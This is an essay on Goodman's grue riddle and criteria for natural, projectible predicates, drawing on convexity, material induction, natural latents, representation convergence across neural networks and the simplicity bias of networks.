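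Suppose hue runs from 0, pure green, to 10, pure blue, with everything below 5 counting as green and the rest as blue. Let the second dimension be the day of first observation, and suppose the definition of grue switches from green to blue on day 100. A stone of hue 1 first seen on day 90 is grue, and so is a stone of hue 7 first seen on day 150. Halfway between them is a stone of hue 4 first seen on day 120, which is not grue because it is green and was first seen after the switch. The grue region is therefore not convex, whereas the green region is, since any point between two green stones is also green.

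A grue speaker could redraw the space with a hue scale that flips on day 100, which would make grue a single band and split green in two. Gärdenfors replies that nobody can choose the dimensions this way, because they come from perception. Psychologists can reconstruct them from people's judgements of how similar colours look. This separates green from grue, but on the basis of human perception, so it doesn't explain why properties that are convex for us should predict well.

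The philosopher Mormann argues that convexity is ill-defined and unstable in many colour spaces. On a colour circle, for instance, opposite hues are joined by two equally short routes, so "between" has no single meaning. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, contrasts Gärdenfors's theory with a more general framework in which a concept can be a region of any shape. The convexity criterion also admits properties that are hardly natural, such as "not black", which can form a convex region if black occupies only the tip of the colour space.

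Scorzato adds that convexity alone can't decide between whole theories. Some of the best theories rely on things that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and for these the choice of distance is arbitrary. Someone can also build an absurd theory entirely from convex properties by stating a crude rule and adding a long list of exceptions.

### Local facts instead of a general rule

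Norton (2021) argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the search for a general criterion is a mistake and that each domain has its own inductive logic, which depends on the facts of that domain.

*A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2022) uses Marie Curie's work on radium as an example. After years of work, Curie had a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. From this one sample she stated what form radium chloride crystals take in general. The sample was also in Paris and at room temperature, but she didn't generalise those properties. Haüy's Principle, a hard-won result of nineteenth-century chemistry, entitled her to generalise the crystal form. According to this principle, each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. The inference was still risky, because some substances form more than one type of crystal.

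Norton also shows how a local fact can replace an appeal to simplicity. Galileo found that a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal intervals of time. The sequence might continue with the odd numbers 9, 11, 13, or with the odd primes 11, 13, 17. Galileo's ratios did not depend on his unit of time, and this rules out the primes. If we double the unit, the odd numbers give 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are still in the ratio 1, 3, 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 24, which are in the ratio 1, 3, 6. The ratios are the same for every unit only if the total distance is proportional to some power p of the time. The distance in the second interval is then 2^p − 1 times the distance in the first. Galileo found that it was 3 times as far, so p is 2 and the sequence continues with the odd numbers.

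For emeralds, Norton at first cited the fact that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour. No corresponding fact holds for grue-like properties. By 2022 he had changed his view of the example, because emeralds are a variety of the mineral beryl, and gemologists call beryl an emerald only if impurities have coloured it green. "All emeralds are green" is therefore true by definition, and green is probably not projectible for beryl itself. This makes emeralds a bad example, but Goodman's riddle works equally well with red marbles.

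Norton accepts that the local facts themselves rest on further inductions, which depend on further facts. A critic can then replace every one of those facts with a grue-like counterpart, until there are two versions of the whole of science. Norton replies that the two versions would describe the same world. For example, if all lengths and times doubled overnight and all masses halved, no physical law would reveal the change, leaving gravity aside. An emerald that used to reflect light at 550 terahertz would now reflect it at 275, but every instrument would have changed too and would still read 550.

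I think this reply works against the critic who changes everything. A predictor that switches only the colour of emeralds does make a different prediction, but Norton can appeal to facts about gems to answer it. Scorzato still finds the theory incomplete because it does not identify the unstated assumptions that scientists use.

### When gerrymandered properties will do

A rule that bans unnatural predicates would also ban many good inductions. Richard Swinburne gave priority to predicates that we can apply without knowing how a thing is related to a particular time or place. "Born in France" is not such a predicate, but a pollster can project it from a random sample. In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) therefore ask instead when the frequency of a property in a sample is a reliable guide to its frequency in the whole domain.

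They give two conditions. The first is random sampling, in which every set of n objects in the domain has the same chance of being the sample. The second is domain stability, which requires that which objects have which intrinsic properties must not depend on which objects end up in the sample. A property is intrinsic if whether an object has it depends only on what the object and its parts are like.

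The argument relies on the fact that most large subsets of a domain have nearly the same proportion of any given property as the domain itself. In simulations with samples of 100 from a domain of 10,000, Thorn and Schurz found an average error of just under 4 percentage points in the worst case, when half the objects had the property. The objects with the property need not have anything else in common. If someone marks 3,000 out of 10,000 emeralds on a whim, a random sample of 100 will contain about 30 marked ones. Even a gerrymandered property is projectible in this sense, provided that its boundary was chosen independently of the sample.

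Extrapolating with grue fails because whether the predicate applies to a thing depends on whether that thing was sampled. Thorn and Schurz use a version that applies to a thing if it is green and in the sample, or not green and not in the sample. Suppose the sample is 100 of 10,000 emeralds. If all the emeralds are green, this predicate applies to the whole sample but to only 1% of the domain. If 80% are green, it applies to about 80% of the sample and 21% of the domain. The sample proportion is close to the domain proportion only when about half the emeralds are green.

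A grue speaker could object that someone might fix the grue set first and let greenness depend on the sample. Thorn and Schurz agree that a programmer could set up the simulation that way. But they say that greenness is an intrinsic property of real stones and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about a matter of fact. They base this on science and common sense, and don't claim to refute a sceptic.

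#### Properties that identify the sample

Some intrinsic properties also cause trouble. Suppose that every emerald has a unique mass and that we have weighed those in the sample. The predicate "blue, or has one of these masses" applies to all of them and concerns only intrinsic properties, but projecting it would lead us to conclude that nearly every other emerald is blue. Thorn and Schurz exclude it with a rule against self-defeating projections. Roughly, we should not project a predicate if our evidence that the sampled objects satisfy it also shows that they have some other property that we know has a different frequency outside the sample. If the remaining inductions still contradict each other or our background knowledge, we give up all those involved in the conflict. A further rule sets aside needlessly broad predicates, such as "blue or not a cube", that would cause sound inductions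 to be involved in such conflicts.

These rules severely limit what anyone can learn about a function from a sample. Thorn and Schurz consider a device that takes a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Its outputs for a thousand random inputs all fit some function f, but they also fit a rival like Lauc's twin, which disagrees with f on every other input. Each input is unique, so the inputs identify the sample as the masses did, and neither function is projectible, even if f is as familiar as "1 for even numbers, 0 for odd". Thorn and Schurz think that only background expectations about such devices could justify choosing f over its rival.

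That seems too strict if someone wrote f down before drawing the sample. The counting argument then applies to "agrees with f" as it does to any other fixed property, but not to the rival, which nobody could have constructed before seeing the sample. The Occam bound also requires the code to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

The permissive account also shares the bound's main limitation of covering only the source we sampled. It therefore offers little guidance on extrapolation in time unless we assume that emeralds from before the date are in effect a random sample of all emeralds.

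#### Natural categories in small samples

Thorn and Schurz find a modest advantage for natural properties. They simulated domains of a million objects, each a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1. The objects were scattered around eight randomly placed prototypes, which stood for natural kinds. They made one set of categories by cutting the first dimension into eight equal slices, regardless of the kinds. They made the other by k-means clustering, which groups the sampled objects so that each lies as close as possible to the centre of its group. For each of six sample sizes, they generated 100,000 domains and compared each category's frequency in the sample with its frequency in the domain.

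The clustered categories gave smaller errors in small samples, but the advantage disappeared as the samples grew. Thorn and Schurz call the difference small but expect it to matter for survival, so that creatures using natural categories would replace those that did not.

The slices are also convex, so convexity did not produce the advantage. The comparison does not isolate naturalness either, because the clustering drew its categories from the sample, while the slices were fixed beforehand. Running the same simulation on domains without clusters would show how much of the gain comes from drawing categories from the sample. The study also measured only how common each category was, not whether belonging to a category helps to predict an object's other properties, which is the main thing people want from natural kinds.

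### Restricting the language by what we can measure

Scorzato, in a proposal from July 2025, returns to description length and restricts the languages in which we may count it. A theory must list, among its assumptions, a set of quantities that it takes to be directly measurable, each with a stated precision. From these it must be possible to define everything else that the theory treats as measurable. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they meet both of these conditions:

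- They are logically equivalent.
- Their measurable properties match one to one, and each matched pair gives the same outcomes with the same precision.

The complexity of a theory M is then

C(M) = the smallest length of the assumptions of M′, over all formulations M′ equivalent to M, in any language.

The restriction rests on the postulate that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a convex region of error around it. For example, a thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". The postulate borrows Gärdenfors's convexity requirement but applies it only to directly measurable quantities, and only within the margin of error.

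Suppose an emerald is first seen at about the date in the definition of grue, and someone measures its colour and times the sighting with a clock accurate to within a minute. In ordinary terms the result is a single region, green and within a minute of the date. In terms of grue and bleen it is two separate regions, grue before the date and bleen after it. A grue speaker who insists on a single region must either enlarge it and lose precision or shrink it and claim precision that the instruments don't have. Either change makes the grue description no longer equivalent to the ordinary one.

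Scorzato argues that an instrument that detected grue directly, and as precisely as ordinary instruments work, would require a new physical quantity and new laws. The grue theory would also have to keep the old quantities, because some things stay green past the date in grue's definition, so it would be longer than the ordinary theory.

Well after the date in grue's definition, nobody can look at a drawer of green emeralds with no record of when each was first seen and tell which are grue. Scorzato illustrates how widely this problem applies with a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its believers assume that people rarely lie, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could hide the exception by inventing a word for everyone else and saying that the people it describes rarely lie. But to use that word throughout science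 without losing accuracy, researchers would have to ask the respondents to every survey, on any subject, whether they had lived in Bielefeld.

The definition also seems to block a subtler version of the Ξ trick, in which someone keeps the measured quantities and replaces only the equations with a single symbol. The assumptions must include everything needed to derive the results, even the mathematics, so anyone using the symbol would still have to write out what it stands for.

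My main doubt is that, before the date, the case against grue assumes that clocks and colour meters will keep working as they do now, which is itself an extrapolation. Scorzato would not count this as a failure, since he does not try to show that simple theories are likely to succeed. He describes how scientists choose between theories, saying that they prefer one to another if it is better in accuracy or simplicity and worse in neither. The test of this description is whether it matches choices on which scientists broadly agree, and he knows of no published counterexample. In practice nobody can search through every equivalent formulation of a theory, so he lets scientists estimate complexity from the language they already use.

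### Applying the criteria to a learned feature

If a trained network has an internal feature that is active for some inputs and not for others, we can treat the feature as a predicate and ask whether it is fit for extrapolation. The criteria require different checks and different prior knowledge. They also differ in whether they could justify a prediction without assuming what they are meant to show. An appeal to past success could not, because inferring future success from past success raises the same riddle.

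| Criterion | What to check | What we need to know first | Is it circular as a justification of predictive success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Whether earlier tasks relied on the feature | A record of use and a way of counting it | Yes |
| Evolved similarity | Whether inputs that share the feature look alike to people | Human similarity judgements | Yes |
| Lewis's naturalness | How long its definition is in physical terms, which is rarely practical | Which properties are perfectly natural | Yes in practice, because the list comes from science |
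| Convexity | Whether inputs between two members are also members | A space and a measure of distance | Yes, if the reason for trusting convex features is that they have worked |
| Local facts | Whether a known fact makes the feature stable in this domain | The fact itself | It passes the question on to the evidence for that fact |
| Permissive account | Whether the feature was fixed before a random sample was drawn | How the sample arose | The counting argument is not, but the evidence for its conditions is inductive |
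| Measurement constraint | How long its definition is in terms of measured inputs | What the instruments measure, and how precisely | It offers no such justification |

For a network, the nearest thing to a record of use is pretraining, the first long stage of training on broad data. Convexity is easy to test, but the result can vary by layer, since a region that is convex in one layer of a network may not be in the next. Some researchers avoid choosing a distance by looking for natural latents, which are unobserved variables that meet certain statistical conditions. The measurement constraint works poorly for images, because if the measured inputs are pixels, "dog" has a very long definition while many useless textures have short ones.

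A network that grades gems from photographs might have a feature that is active for green stones photographed in laboratory A and blue stones photographed anywhere else. The permissive account lets us estimate how often this gerrymandered feature will be active in new photographs drawn at random from the same collection. The measurement constraint counts against the feature because its definition needs the laboratory as well as the colour. Neither the account nor the constraint gives us reason to expect a particular result from a laboratory that has not yet sent photographs. We need a local fact for that, such as that stones don't change colour when moved to another building.

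## A statistical test for natural variables

Entrenchment, convexity and most other criteria for natural predicates rely on human habits, human perception or an existing body of science. A more recent proposal uses only probabilities. It applies to latents, the unobserved variables a model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature that explains why two thermometers agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when the information in one agent's latent is guaranteed to be in another agent's model, whatever latents the second agent uses. They prove that this guarantee requires two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and call a latent natural if it meets both.

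The question is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth describes an everyday abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. For example, someone meeting a train needs to know when it will arrive, but not where each passenger is sitting. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of mind and machine form roughly the same ones. If so, there is a reason to prefer human concepts besides our habit of using them.

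### Mediation and redundancy

Let X1 and X2 be two observables, such as measurements made in two places, and let Λ be a latent.

- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither observable tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X1, X2 given Λ) = P(X1 given Λ) × P(X2 given Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable is enough, on its own, to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

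Mediation ensures that the latent includes everything the observables have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. X1 is the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one part of the gas, and X2 is the same for another part well separated from the first. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either part, so it is redundant. The temperature also mediates between the two parts. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, the details of one part give us almost no further information about the other.

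Other summaries of the gas fail one condition. "The temperature, plus the speed of one particular molecule on the left" mediates but is not redundant, because we can't work out that speed from the right-hand part. "Whether the gas is above 20 degrees" is redundant but does not mediate. If we know only that the gas is above 20 degrees, we still learn a lot about the right-hand part by finding that the left-hand part is at 35 degrees.

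We can measure these failures in bits. The entropy H(Λ given X1) is the average number of bits needed to state Λ to someone who knows X1, so redundancy requires both H(Λ given X1) and H(Λ given X2) to be zero. Suppose we toss three fair coins and call the results S, N1 and N2. X1 consists of S and N1, and X2 consists of S and N2, so S is a shared bit, while N1 and N2 are private noise.

| Candidate latent | Bits X1 and X2 still share once we know it | H(Λ given X1) | H(Λ given X2) |
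|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S and N1 together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether S and N1 match | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only S passes. Adding N1 to S does not affect mediation, but N1 cannot be inferred from X2, so the combined latent fails redundancy by one bit.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is any variable we can compute from either of them alone, then Λ determines Λ′. Because Λ mediates, X1 and X2 are independent for any fixed value of Λ. But we can compute Λ′ from X1 or from X2, and the two results always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows just one value of Λ′.

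It follows that every mediator contains all the information in a natural latent. In the coin example, any latent that explains the connection between X1 and X2 must contain S, perhaps mixed with other information. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so there is at most one, apart from differences in labelling.

The second theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2. Each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because once X1 is known, learning X2 reveals nothing more about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could equally use X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2.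 Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Exact natural latents are rare, because even a slight measurement error breaks redundancy. Approximate versions of the theorems cover realistic cases. If X1 and X2 still share up to *a* bits of information once we know Λ, and knowing either observable leaves at most *b* bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most *a* + 2*b*.

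Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, except when the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The bias therefore determines the recorded majority to within about 0.12 bits.

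An earlier definition allowed natural latents to include irrelevant random noise. In principle, this makes little difference for latents over two observables. A computer-checked proof from 2026 shows that if such a latent nearly meets the earlier definition, a noise-free latent exists whose total error is at most a constant factor larger.

### Green and grue under the test

To apply the test to grue, we need two observations of the same thing. In this version of the riddle, a grue stone is green until the date and blue from then on, and a bleen stone is the reverse. Let X1 be a stone's colour the day before the date and X2 its colour the day after. Suppose half the stones start out green and half blue.

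| | Green, then green | Green, then blue | Blue, then green | Blue, then blue | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours persist | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | green or blue |
| Colours switch | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | grue or bleen |

If colours persist, "green or blue" is redundant, because we get the same answer from X1 as from X2. It also mediates, since it determines both observations. "Grue or bleen" fails the test, because a stone that stays green is grue on the first day and bleen on the second, so we get conflicting answers from X1 and X2. If colours switch, "grue or bleen" passes the test and "green or blue" fails.

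Someone who has seen stones only before the date knows that half are green and half are blue, which is true in both rows. To run the test, they need a joint distribution that covers both days, and by choosing one they have already answered Goodman's question. The test finds the natural variables relative to that distribution, so it can't be used to decide which distribution to believe.

Less extreme beliefs make the symmetry clearer. If a jeweller is 99% sure that colours persist, X2 leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the colour before the date. It leaves the same amount for a grue speaker who is 99% sure that colours switch. Entropy does not depend on what the values are called, so neither speaker can improve a score by renaming the colours. This is an advantage over criteria based on word counts or mentions of a date, but it also means that the score cannot favour green.

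The test is more useful when we have data from both sides of the boundary. Suppose the gem-grading network has a feature that is active for green stones in laboratory A and blue stones elsewhere. If laboratories A and B photograph the same green and blue stones, we can recover each stone's colour from either set of photographs, but the feature is active for each stone in only one set. This shows that the feature is gerrymandered relative to these two laboratories.

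### What else the theorems assume

The second theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables, though they can disagree about everything else. The jeweller and the grue speaker don't agree about X2, so the theorem gives them no guarantee.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into observables in the same way. In the coin example, which has two copies of S and two private bits, suppose we put both copies of S in one observable and both private bits in the other. These observables are independent, so a constant mediates between them, and by the first theorem only a constant can be redundant. S therefore fails the test under this division, although it was the natural latent under the original one.

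The same thing can happen to temperature. Suppose we divide an ideal gas into the positions of its molecules and their velocities, instead of into left and right. In a fixed container at equilibrium, the positions carry no information about the temperature, so temperature is no longer redundant. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind observables separated in space or time, which is sensible, but the mathematics doesn't require it. So the problem of choosing a vocabulary partly returns as the problem of choosing how to divide the data.

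*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) goes further and makes the quality of an abstraction depend entirely on the questions we want to ask with it. Natural latents depend less on our questions, because the same latent serves everyone who accepts the same observables and probabilities. But they help only with questions about what separate observables have in common, so temperature, for example, doesn't help someone find a particular molecule.

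Many pairs of observables have no good natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly. Suppose X1 is a fair coin toss and X2 is a copy of it with a one in ten chance of error. Taking X1 itself as the latent misses the redundancy condition by 0.47 bits, and taking a constant misses the mediation condition by 0.53 bits. Much of what people want to predict, such as a child's height from a parent's, involves noisy links like this.

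### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why learners might tend to find natural latents. When a system predicts some observations from others, limited capacity favours keeping only the smallest mediator. When a system's inputs are unreliable, this favours tracking whatever it can recover from several of them. They offer these as intuitions, not theorems, so experiments are needed to test whether learners converge on natural latents.

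As evidence that they do, Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, which proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Its best-known test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so we can find the ten pictures that a vision network places nearest to a given picture, and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share.

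*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million candidate neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) tried better captions.

| Networks compared | Candidates | Neighbours in common | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (chance level) | 1,024 | about 1% | Koepke and colleagues |
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions | 1,024 | 13.5% | Koepke and colleagues |
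| Vision and language, more informative captions | 1,024 | over 30% | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two vision or two language networks | 1,024 | about 50% | Herbst and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 15 million | 0.8% | Koepke and colleagues |
| Two vision or two language networks | 1 million and 15 million | 35–62% | Koepke and colleagues |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be the few other vehicles. In a large one, the vision network can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but not fine detail. When they compared the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse in overlap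 at least partly to this change of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million candidates are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024.

A separate dispute concerns measures that compare all the similarities among the inputs at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these scores rise with network width even when the networks are unrelated. Reporting only the best match between any two layers also favours deeper networks. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled pairs produce. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one global measure but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between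 them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues found that the correction itself can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. But the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of the best match. They regard global convergence as an open question.

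The claim that stronger models agree more also depends on the data. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia captions and found that recent ones no longer follow the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models on detailed captions written by people. They found that agreement with a vision network had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a broad test of knowledge, but no significant correlation with scores on mathematical word problems. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how much their representations change when someone describes the same scene in other words, and that the usual agreement scores don't separate this from how well the models represent the scene itself.

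The best-supported conclusion is that vision and language networks agree well above chance about broad categories, but much less than two networks of the same kind do.

### What convergence shows about naturalness

None of these scores tests mediation or redundancy, and in some ways they understate how much information networks share. In the car example, the car's pose and model name are like the private bits N1 and N2. They change which neighbours are nearest, but both networks can still represent that it is a car. Natural latents would lead us to expect agreement on broad categories and disagreement about details that only one source records. But private detail may not explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues found that lengthening captions stops improving agreement at about 100 to 250 words, and they argue that the two kinds of network organise fine detail differently. The networks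 could still share information about that detail, since two networks can both represent a dog's breed but place the breeds at different distances from one another.

The scores can also overstate the evidence that models converge on natural variables. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights and only 0.612 between trained ones, so similarity can come from the architecture alone. Trained models also learn from overlapping data, much of it written by people, so human concepts may reach them through the text and captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging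 to.

Agreement is also weaker for individual features than for larger structures. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of one language model. They changed only the random starting weights, but just 30% of the features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that recurring features carry most of the useful signal. The others vary from run to run, but groups of them cover much the same directions in the model's activity each time.

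This is less of a problem for natural latents than it may seem, because the theorems are about information rather than single features, so they can still apply when a network splits one concept across several features. The theorems prove only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and finding that function for a real model is a separate problem.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere, so any claim of convergence is relative to the inputs compared. This is the test's main limit for extrapolation, and it is the one the grue example exposed. Two networks trained on emeralds from before the date could agree about the neighbours of every emerald in the test and still represent later emeralds differently. If they had the same inductive bias, they could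 also agree about later emeralds and both be wrong.

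## Which functions neural networks prefer by default

Two networks can agree about every future emerald merely because they share an inductive bias, so it matters where that bias comes from. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. The most common curve, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training starts from random weights, which an optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples.

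The bias depends on the architecture (how the units are arranged), the activation function, the initialisation (the distribution of the starting weights), the optimiser and the input encoding. Even without training, random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

### Sampling random networks

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this for functions that take seven bits and return 0 or 1. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 answers describes it completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all of them. Mingard and colleagues gave it random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice.

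No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so they used a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. With the inputs in a fixed order, the method scans the string of answers and builds a dictionary of the patterns in it. A repetitive string needs a smaller dictionary than a random one.

The probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity K, much as in the prior 2^−L. But the number of functions with complexity K roughly doubles with each extra bit, and the two effects cancel:

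2^K functions × 2^−K each = 1.

The random network was therefore about as likely to compute a function from one level of complexity as from any other. There are few simple functions and many complex ones, so each simple function gets a larger share of the probability than each complex one.

A modest change in the starting weights upsets this balance. With an S-shaped activation function called tanh, raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 puts the network into a regime physicists call chaotic. The simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14, and the complex functions are so numerous that together they are more probable. If probability fell as 2^−0.9K instead of 2^−K, for example, the functions at one level of complexity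 would together be 2^10, or about a thousand, times as probable as those 100 bits simpler.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes on them, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test half. The ordinary network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The two networks had the same architecture, training data and optimiser, so the difference came from the starting weights.

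The random networks could also be used to predict the results of training. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, the expression behind the Occam bound. Multiplying this probability by the prior for each level of complexity closely predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found. So in this small system, SGD mostly finds functions that random weights already tend to produce. Larger starting weights also worsened generalisation on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), but those networks were too large for the same calculation.

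### What sets the preferred complexity

Not every network prefers simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues measured the complexity of untrained networks in three ways: how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes, the order of polynomial needed to approximate the output, and how well the output compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

| Effect on complexity | Components |
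|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar activation functions, small weights, layer normalisation (which rescales the signals in a layer), residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) |
| None | Number of units in a layer |
| Higher | Other activation functions such as tanh and sine, large weights, more layers, multiplying internal signals together |

Two of these effects don't occur in ReLU networks without such multiplication, which stay simple at any depth and with weights of any size. The same components matter in transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from the language model GPT-2 with random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

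Teney and colleagues also built a network that favours no frequency over any other. It can learn its training data but is useless in practice. An earlier experiment had found that networks with random weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this result with an ordinary network but not with the unbiased one. This explains why the result only appears to conflict with Ebtekar and colleagues' point that drawing rules at random until one passes a test teaches nothing about other cases. Most settings of an ordinary network's weights give simple functions, so drawing weights evenly favours simple functions instead of drawing all functions evenly.

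The optimiser can also affect which function a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On clusters of points, gradient descent found a straight boundary, while Adam found a curved one closer to the best possible. In Mingard and colleagues' Boolean experiments, other optimisers gave broadly the same results as SGD, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the task.

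### When a weaker preference for simplicity does better

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a search procedure to design the activation function, which they represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

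On image classification, the search rediscovered a smooth version of ReLU and gained very little. When the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new curves clearly outperformed ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The new curves also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which decision trees usually outperform ordinary networks. A small change in one column, such as from Sunday to Monday, can change the right answer abruptly, and a preference for smooth functions makes this hard to learn. On 22 arithmetic tasks, a single curve learned from all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.

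ReLU's success with images may therefore reflect years of trial and error on image tasks. Teney and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity works well on average, but it could still fail on whole classes of problem.

A preference for the right level of complexity does not guarantee generalisation either. One of the 2024 experiments asked networks to add up several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2. ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalised only for M = 10, where the answer changes least often as the sum rises. Teney and colleagues also tuned the preferred complexity of networks with other activation functions. Some of these networks solved all three versions, but others still failed, so a single complexity score does not fully describe which functions a network prefers.

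### The same preference with different inputs

These measures of simplicity all take the inputs as given. Suppose a network sorts green and blue stones into two trays. One input bit records whether a stone is green, and another records whether it was first observed after the date in the definition of grue. All the training stones were first observed before that date. The green ones go into tray 1 and the blue ones into tray 0, so "tray 1 if green" and "tray 1 if grue" both fit the training data.

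| Stone | Green? | Late? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, early | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, early | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, late | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, late | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grue is the exclusive or (XOR) of green and late, meaning it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Green is likewise the XOR of grue and late, so replacing the pair (green, late) with (grue, late) loses no information.

In the smallest possible network, a single unit whose weights start at zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The "late" input is 0 for every training stone, so its weight stays at zero and the unit learns to use only the first bit. A late green stone therefore goes into tray 1 if that bit is "green" and into tray 0 if it is "grue".

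No choice of architecture or optimiser avoids this, because the training data are the same in both encodings, consisting of (1, 0) with the answer 1 and (0, 0) with the answer 0. Given the same random numbers, training must therefore produce the same network in both cases. If that network sorts late stones by colour under one encoding, it sorts them by grue and bleen under the other.

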